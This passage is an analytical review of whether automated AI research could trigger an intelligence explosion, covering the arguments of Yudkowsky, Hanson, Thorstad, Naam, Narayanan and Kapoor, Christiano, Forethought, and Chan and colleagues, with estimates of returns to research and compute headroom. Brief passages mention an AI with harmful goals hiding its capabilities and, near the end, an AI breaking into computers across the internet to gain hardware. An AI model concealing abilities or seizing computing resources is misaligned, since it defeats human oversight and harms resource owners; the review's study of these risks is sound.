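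Yudkowsky's second reply was that the specialised AIs in Hanson's economy could not match people in a demanding field without general intelligence, because human experts draw on everything else they know. By the time these AIs were good enough to drive the economy, he thought, each would be able to work on AI itself, and one could still set off an intelligence explosion.

Recent models only partly fit this reply. They learned from material in almost every field, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but their abilities are far more uneven than a human expert's. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's job. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, so he has no reason to play down the models' generality.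 Such uneven abilities leave more room for specialisation and trade than Yudkowsky allowed.

### How fast must ideas get harder to find?

The second argument, which doesn't depend on trade, is that each gain takes more work than the last if an AI's developers, or the AI itself, make the easiest and most useful improvements first. This alone doesn't prevent an explosion, because the AI doing the work is also getting better.

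If an AI with twice the ability does research twice as fast, growth is exponential when each doubling of ability takes exactly twice as much work as the one before, because every doubling then takes the same time. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles. A sceptic must therefore show that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to prevent this acceleration, or that extra ability adds little to the speed of research.

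A program can't be more than 100% efficient at a given task on a given computer, so one that is already at 25% can double its efficiency only twice. Compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs run only three to eight times faster. But a compiler mostly keeps the method that the programmer chose. In simulations of magnetised fluids, researchers who also changed the method gained about a thousandfold. An AI able to choose its own algorithms would have more room for improvement than a compiler, though nobody knows how much.

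AI that improves itself could still progress slowly. Suppose AI reaches the level of the whole research community after 80 years of human work, and then adds one more year's worth of progress each year. It improves by 1/80, or 1.25%, a year. Even if its research speeds up in proportion to its ability, that ability takes about 55 years to double. The doubling time is this long only because the estimate assumes the AI works at the same speed as the people it replaces. If it did a hundred times as much research per year, its ability would double in less than seven months.

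### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed case of this kind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and improve themselves. He questions only how fast their intelligence would grow and for how long. The singularity hypothesis requires this growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, imagines a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

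Thorstad treats the prediction of an intelligence explosion as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

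Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because chip makers offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with far more money and staff. Thorstad thinks handing research to an AI would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

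Bottlenecks could stop the process sooner. If an AI makes nine-tenths of a task instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole task goes only ten times faster. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight.

Thorstad's last argument is about what "more intelligent" means. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

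Thorstad uses these points against two defences of an explosion. Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer would build a proportionally more intelligent machine, and pointed to the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could design. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern continues. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing lacked his gift for designing machines.

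Bostrom's formula for the growth of an AI's intelligence divides design effort by difficulty. Growth reaches infinity if effort rises with the AI's intelligence and difficulty falls at the same rate. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that human engineers had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the chip figures show that their effort had grown enormously.

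### Where the chip figures lead

Thorstad's figures for chips support his case less than they first appear to. Moore's Law held for about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If research effort per doubling grew eighteenfold over that time, each doubling took only about 14% more work than the last, far below the 100% at which growth stops accelerating. If the engineers ran on the chips they design, as in Yudkowsky's old example, and the first doubling took two years, the second would take about fourteen months. The whole series would end in under five years, compared with four if the difficulty never increased.

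This is not a forecast, since engineers also need factories, but it shows that diminishing returns can be severe by ordinary standards and still too weak to prevent an explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same argument about AI software. It finds that the software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. However, it measures effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growing amount of compute they use for experiments.

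The engineers in the example must become twice as productive each time their chips double in speed, so Thorstad's better defence is his claim that extra computing power adds little intelligence. His evidence for this depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means the stronger player can expect ten times the weaker player's score. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has a natural unit of intelligence that would settle whether such progress is steady or exponential. Board game ratings also don't measure how much faster research goes when the AI doing it improves, which is the practical question.

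Thorstad also argues only against a very strong version of the intelligence explosion. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten a process that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An AI that made ten years of progress in six months and then slowed down would be consistent with his paper but still count as an intelligence explosion. Such a burst also doesn't require growth towards infinity. Ord shows that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed to go round the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

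### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist known for early forecasts of cheap solar power and batteries, tries to measure how strong the loop is now. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses an economic model and the best data he could find, and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he thinks AI already has superhuman abilities in some narrow areas.

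On a scale where a loop that just sustains itself has a k of one, Naam's estimate corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2. The sum 1 + k + k² + … is then between 1.11 and 1.25, so the feedback would add 11% to 25% to what people would achieve without it. Progress would be faster than with human research alone, but people would still set its pace.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel achieve less than many people believe. The economics writer Noah Smith published the essay on his blog and later summarised its evidence in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to Smith, Naam relies on OpenAI data in which AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argues that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the previous one, that faster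 progress requires exponentially more money and compute, and that AI progress has not yet accelerated. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that repetition and friction will grow as developers add more agents and compute.

Naam also suggests that developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. This offers an answer to Yudkowsky, who thought it would be a strange coincidence if AI research became harder at the same rate as AI became better at it. If the loop is weak, progress can stay smooth without the two rates matching exactly, but only if companies keep spending more.

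The evidence about acceleration has become the weakest part of Naam's case. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas share his doubts about an explosion and find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, but Smith reports that they also find progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are, also finds that progress has sped up. In November 2026 it assessed Anthropic's internal data and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Smith cautions that the data are private and that the assessment uses Anthropic's own measure of capability.

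A speed-up is compatible with a k well below one, which gives a single boost followed by steady progress at the new pace. But k may rise, which could undermine Naam's forecast. An AI that can do only short pieces of research leaves the rest to people, and its contribution could grow quickly once it handles longer pieces. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. For the same reason, METR (2026) wants economic models of the loop as well as records of past progress, to help determine whether five years of rapid growth in capabilities are about to accelerate.

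Patel expects AIs to become good at AI research because they improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. He thinks AI research has many measures a computer can calculate, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A critic objected that choosing a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel answered that real advances improve many measures at once. The transformer, for example, came from research on translation and proved useful for generating images. He expects AIs doing AI research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

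Patel's examples show that a good idea can spread widely once someone has found it. They are weaker evidence of how much harder the next idea will be to find, which is what Naam's estimate depends on.

### Slow adoption and slow capability growth

The best-known argument of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor is about how people use AI, though they are often counted among those who expect it to improve slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate, superintelligent species. They use "normal" to describe AI as it is, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it.

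In slides on the same work, Narayanan separates new methods, the products companies build from them, and the slower process of people adopting those products and adapting their lives to them. A better language model belongs to the first stage and an AI code editor to the second. He told the technology publisher O'Reilly that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day.

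Slow adoption by the public doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates three beliefs that often go together, namely that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Evidence about ordinary users bears mainly on the third, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't base their case on disappointing models either. In their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned readers who had adopted their view after the release of GPT-5 that one product should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI.

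In a 2026 note on a chart of how far Anthropic had automated its own work, Narayanan also argued that automating research tasks is different from automating the whole research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write almost all of their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, so he expects no sudden jump in progress even if every task is automated.

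He also points out that collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures, even though individual researchers have become more productive. If laboratories all consult similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike and the slowdown may get worse.

The software precedent shows that much human work can remain after the most visible part of a job has been automated, but not that this work will always need people. Developers are also trying to automate the skill of deciding what to build, and Patel's checkable measures may make that easier in AI research than in most businesses. Narayanan leaves that possibility open. He treats a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, as the point at which human control could fail, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on it.

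### Which of the scenario's conditions they would accept

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, programmers have only partial insight, the AI can't take over its own development, people drive the progress throughout, and extra hardware doesn't set off an intelligence explosion. Each of these authors would accept some of these conditions.

| | Would accept | Would reject or qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Partial insight, since progress comes from many small methods; no single AI runs away | People drive progress only until the economy moves to a faster mode of growth |
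| Thorstad | Extra hardware alone brings no explosion | He grants that AI may improve itself, and denies that rapid gains would last |
| Naam | More compute and money mainly keep progress going | AI already helps to improve itself, though too weakly to run away |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People remain the bottleneck in research | AI may do nearly every task that people can specify, and a closed loop could remove the bottleneck |

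None of them has to assume, as Yudkowsky's scenario does, that AI can't really handle changing itself. They expect AI to take part in its own improvement but think the gains will be shared, small or slow to accumulate. Their view also has no stopping point near the level of the best human researchers, where Yudkowsky placed one. If self-improvement is too weak to cause runaway progress below that level, then on their account nothing special happens when AI passes it, and progress could continue smoothly into the range that he said it should not reach.

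## The case that progress can be smooth and still outrun people

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. He has long thought, like Hanson, that AI will more likely than not advance without a sudden leap, but he shares Yudkowsky's expectation that it will leave people far behind. He thinks this will happen if AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, even if no AI rewrites itself.

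### Christiano's test

A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. Christiano (2018) concluded from this in *Takeoff speeds* that AI a little less capable than the AI people worry about would arrive earlier and would already transform the world. He expected economic growth at that stage to be almost as fast as under the more capable AI.

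He turned this into a test. If takeoff is slow, world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over a complete eight-year period before it first doubles within two.

"Slow" is relative here. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, yet the one-year doubling would begin only two years after the four-year doubling ended. AI Impacts compares this test with Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

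The test also measures economic growth, which may not track AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until just before it dominates. For example, a sector that made up 1% of world output and grew tenfold every year would add 9% to output in its first year and 90% in its second. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes other reasons Yudkowsky distrusted the test. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market, and an AI with harmful goals might hide what it can do. A failed test therefore would not prove that AI itself had improved suddenly.

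Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff, and in 2022, when Alexander wrote, he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. His timelines have since become much shorter. In Patel's November interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. His main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He also sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth, though he meant how well society would cope, not how steadily AI capabilities would improve.

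Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the picture remarkably close to the one Christiano might have drawn in 2016, apart from the dates. The dates matter for the test because world output still takes decades to double. If superintelligence arrived within a year and growth took off at once, the one-year doubling could come first and Christiano's 2018 forecast would fail.

### Mediocre before great

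Christiano argues that self-improving AI won't cause a sudden explosion, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He expects AI to speed up research a little, then noticeably, then greatly, so that growth accelerates throughout without jumping.

Yudkowsky replied with his chain-reaction comparison, in which a tiny change in k determines whether the reaction fades or grows. He also objected to the word "before". Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to barely being able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution. The mediocre stage might therefore come only a month or an hour before the great one.

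Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He thought of research as a joint product of human and AI labour. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer human hours, and going from very little human work to none makes little difference. Yudkowsky's view requires a wide gap between AI that helps a little and AI that does everything, and Alexander saw no particular evidence of one. In laboratories, for example, interns do a lot of the work but still need the professor for some problems.

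In a written exchange in 2022, Christiano went further and argued that the critical point has already passed. He thought that people and their tools already form a loop strong enough to grow, though it has been slow compared with a human career. If so, the way to forecast the speed of takeoff is to measure how fast human-led research has been improving AI and then estimate how AI labour would change that rate.

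Christiano also answered the chimpanzee comparison, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for designing technology or accumulating culture, so small changes could bring large, untapped gains. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they would soon find a simple change that made their product ten times better. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but he doubted that it showed what the path to general intelligence would look like. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities developers can already measure and sell.

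### The crossover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from people, and that effort grows as fast as companies can hire and spend. Afterwards, most of it comes from the AI, so every gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

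In its post on Davidson's model, Astral Codex Ten supposes that an early coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems do 2%, 5% and then 50%, and an AI that can do anything people can would do all of it. At 50%, AI contributes as much as people do. If the two contributions simply add up, research then goes only twice as fast as people could manage alone.

That makes the crossover easy to miss. In the earlier example, people add one unit of ability a year and an AI with ability I adds (I/10)² units. The two contributions are equal when ability reaches 10, after about 7.9 years. Ability is then rising by 2 units a year, compared with about 1.7 a year earlier and 2.5 a year later. The curve has no visible break at that point, but it becomes infinite after another 7.9 years.

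Bostrom wrote about a system that improves itself, but the arithmetic is the same if each AI develops its successor instead. An AI whose parameters never change after training can write the code, design the experiments and check the results for the next AI, which then replaces it.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of hardware. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies write them in six weeks. If this pattern continues, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the dates converge on a point eight months after the start. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two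 copies need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half.

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. It has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking, whether because it runs twice as many copies or because each copy is correspondingly better.

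The condition for acceleration follows in three steps.

1. If one doubling of total effort brings r doublings of software, then one doubling of software requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The extra work for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) times the extra work for the one before.
2. When AI does all the research, research effort per month grows in step with the software. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce.
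3. Twice the workforce finishes a given amount of work in half the time. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

| r | Work per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
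| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At r = 1, the work gets harder exactly as fast as the workforce grows, so the pace never changes. At r = 1.5, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. The first takes 1 month, the second 0.79 and the third 0.63, and the whole infinite series adds up to just under five months. Taken literally, this means software would double infinitely many times in that period. But r must fall below one as software approaches physical limits, and the acceleration then ends.

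Software can still improve quickly when r is below one, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in ten months. Forethought thinks this might be about as much as the leading systems now improve in a year, counting hardware growth, but it would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

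The formula also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that steady progress would have to fit through a narrow keyhole. If r is 0.9 or 1.1, the time per doubling changes by only about a factor of two over ten doublings, which amount to a thousandfold improvement. The pace can therefore stay roughly steady over a fairly wide range of r, as long as the improvement eventually stops. But the AI workforce would have set that pace at the start, and people might not be able to keep up with it.

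### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's 2025 analysis starts with a speed-up that doesn't depend on r. Because training an AI takes far more compute than running one copy, a company that finishes training one can use the same hardware to run a great many copies. Forethought expects the first AI able to do all AI research to supply the equivalent of millions of top researchers. It estimated that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guessed that this larger workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

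The size of that workforce is uncertain. If the first such systems need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The jump would then come later, as running costs fell.

Forethought estimated r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, it used the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. For algorithms in general, typical efficiency rose by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7%,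 which gives an r of about 4. Forethought has very little confidence in that last figure.

Computer hardware has had a higher r than any of these. Forethought estimates its historical r at about 7, and at about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Thorstad offered his chip figures as evidence of steep diminishing returns, but they also imply an r of about 5.

Forethought then adjusted the software estimates by judgement. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and fine-tuning, might double r, and so might new capabilities that efficiency figures leave out. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers had made these gains while their hardware was growing, and a software-only loop would not have that help, so Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

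That final range includes the threshold. Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" under these conditions and says that nobody can be confident either way. Its argument relies on ordinary improvements made by a workforce that grows with them, not on a breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects.

How far such an explosion would go depends on how much more efficient software can become. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it hits effective limits, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at a recent rate of about tenfold a year. The paper uses this range as an input to a simulation, and nobody has measured it.

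### Ten times faster in a year and a half

The best-known recent version of the case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, and that governments should prepare now because they will not have time later. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

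One estimate of the AI workforce starts from what a company can run today. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

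They model the feedback loop with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Software quality A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1 − β)·E^λ, where E is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce adds at any moment. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). The proportional growth rate of A therefore rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than one.

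The values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent gains in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

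This is the feedback equation dI/dt = c·I^a again, with a = 1.39. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument had no value for c, which sets the pace. A measured doubling time gives a value if the first fully automated researchers work at least as fast as people do today.

The 76% is lower than the 82% that the simple formula, 2^(1/r − 1), gives when r is 1.39. The two agree only when λ is one, meaning that twice the workforce does twice the work. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own warning that extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is one and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ still at one, it takes a little over 14 months if r is 1.9 and about three years if r is 1.2. None of these is a human pace, but the choice of λ and r clearly affects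 how much warning people would get.

Chan and colleagues say the result holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. They think the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

### How good are the estimates of r?

Ho and Whitfill are cautious about their numbers. The 90% range is entirely above one only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The low ends of the ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 and 0.38.

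They measured research effort by counting published papers, which leaves out a lot of research. For example, the transformer relies on a technique that draws heavily on computer vision, so counting only papers on language omits some of the work behind language models. Including more academic research could raise r, because it has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume it was constant.

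As a check, they used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models in general improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, and got an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method is also flawed, because it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders.

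Both versions treat compute as part of what drove past progress, but in a software-only explosion the workforce would grow while compute stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a simple adjustment for this cuts every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below one. Other models are more favorable to an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports divergent results from two versions of the same analysis.

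Growing compute may also account for some of the measured progress in software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data explains much of the measured gain, and that a handful of inventions that help only at large scale may explain much of the rest. Researchers might find fewer such inventions if they could no longer scale up. But Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, which would mean r is higher.

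The published estimates measure doublings of software by training efficiency, which gives a more capable AI for the same compute, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on running costs. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. This could greatly undervalue the gain, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. It could also overvalue it. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would have little effect on the world.

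Finally, economists built the equation for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

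The estimates of r are good enough to refute the claim that diminishing returns obviously prevent an explosion, but not to show that one will happen. Naam's much lower figure for the strength of the loop does not contradict them, because he measures the loop while people still do most of the research, and r describes what happens once they no longer do.

### What is left of the human pace

In 2008 Yudkowsky exempted the scenario's AI from his argument because its progress would depend on people. That exemption no longer applies if AI research is automated, because an AI's ability then affects how fast its successors improve, even if each system stays as its makers trained it.

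So progress may not keep to a human pace even if AI never modifies itself. The scenario's condition that matters is that people keep doing the research. The curves in this section have no jumps, but their smoothness is little evidence of who sets the pace. Even with r below one, progress would not return to a human pace at once, since the first year after full automation could still bring a very large improvement. For the scenario to hold, either AI must contribute little to research, or something else, such as scarce compute or tasks only people can do, must hold the research back.

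The order in which abilities arrive then matters. Yudkowsky's scenario ends at the level of an average human, who cannot do AI research. If AI gained abilities in the order humans do, it could reach that level before the loop of AI improving AI began. Christiano expected in 2022 that AI would become superhuman at AI research around the same time as at other work. He also expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work.

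Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. It is done on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies doing the automating know it better than any other job. In that case, AI could be running its own development while it is still worse than an average person at many ordinary tasks, and progress would stop being human-paced before AI reached the level Yudkowsky allowed for in the scenario.

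## Would far more hardware make such an AI jump?

Even if people make every change to an AI's design, the AI could leap ahead if it suddenly had far more hardware. Yudkowsky's hardware condition is that a hundredfold increase would not cause such a leap, either because the AI already uses most of the available hardware or because it "scales very poorly". Recent data allow a rough check of both possibilities.

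### Why more hardware might be enough

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky compared an AI that suddenly gains thousands of times more hardware to a growing pile of uranium. Adding uranium doesn't change how an atom splits, but each neutron passes through more uranium and so is more likely to split another atom. This means k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, can rise from below one to above one just because the pile gets bigger.

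How much an AI gains from extra compute depends on how well it uses it. Yudkowsky used chess as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, searched through possible moves one by one, and such programs usually need exponentially more compute for each equal gain in rating. People seem to improve in proportion to the time they spend studying chess, which Yudkowsky attributed to their learning the regularities of the game. He would not have feared Cyc, a hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He suggested that an AI somewhere between Deep Blue and a person might improve 10 times as fast with 10,000 times the compute.

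If the speed of improvement grows as compute raised to some power, this example implies an exponent of 0.25, because 10,000^0.25 = 10. A hundredfold increase in compute would then make the AI improve about 3.2 times as fast. The table's last column shows how long Yudkowsky's slow self-improver would take to do its fifty years of work at each speed, if it did not get any faster along the way.

| Exponent | Speed-up from 100 times the compute | Speed-up from 10,000 times the compute | Fifty years of work, with 100 times the compute |
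|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 32 years |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 10 | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 5 years |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 6 months |

With Yudkowsky's figure, a hundredfold increase in compute gives a large gain, but it leads to FOOM only if the gain feeds back into further improvement. If k rises in proportion to speed, an AI with a k of 0.4 would go to about 1.3 and start to run away. The present loop, which has a k between 0.1 and 0.2 by Naam's estimate, would rise to between 0.3 and 0.6 and stay below the threshold of one. It would take 10,000 times the compute to bring it to between one and two. Yudkowsky's figure was an illustration, not a measurement, so these results show only how much the outcome depends on the exponent.

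The uranium comparison suits a slow self-improver better than the AI in the scenario, which can hardly modify itself and so has almost no k to raise. The risk with that AI is that extra hardware makes it intelligent enough to start doing AI theory. Yudkowsky thought biology offered some support for this. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times as large. Evolution therefore did not need exponentially more brain for each step towards human intelligence. He contrasted human ancestors, whose brains grew fivefold in five million years, with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

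But he also thought that better "software" accounted for most of the difference, and that the brain grew because evolution had made a large one more useful. Developers who added hardware to an unchanged AI would increase its size without improving its software.

### How much room is left

Whether an AI already uses most of the available hardware depends on whether "the AI" means everything a company runs, a single training run, or one running copy of a model.

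Analysts measure AI compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of those in operation. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. Together, the five companies had about 38% of the chips in operation.

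If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown seven to ten times, so a hundredfold increase was physically impossible for a whole company.

A training run uses only a small part of a company's compute. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving users and research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs, which produce the models a company releases, took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese AI companies.

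If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, its final runs used about 5% of its own compute, and the world had between 130 and 200 times as much compute as those runs used. Zunko (2026) reported on the Japanese site Game Spark that a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip had the computing power of three H100s, 100,000 of them would provide about 2% of the world's compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the world has added a great deal since.

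A hundredfold larger training run is therefore just about possible, but it would need most of the AI chips on Earth. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of them, by Epoch AI's count, and use them for many other things. An AI or its developer would have to buy, rent or steal chips that these companies want to keep. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the first AI with general intelligence might quickly earn the money for more hardware by dominating many industries, or might break into computers across the internet. It suggests isolating the AI from the outside world to reduce both risks.

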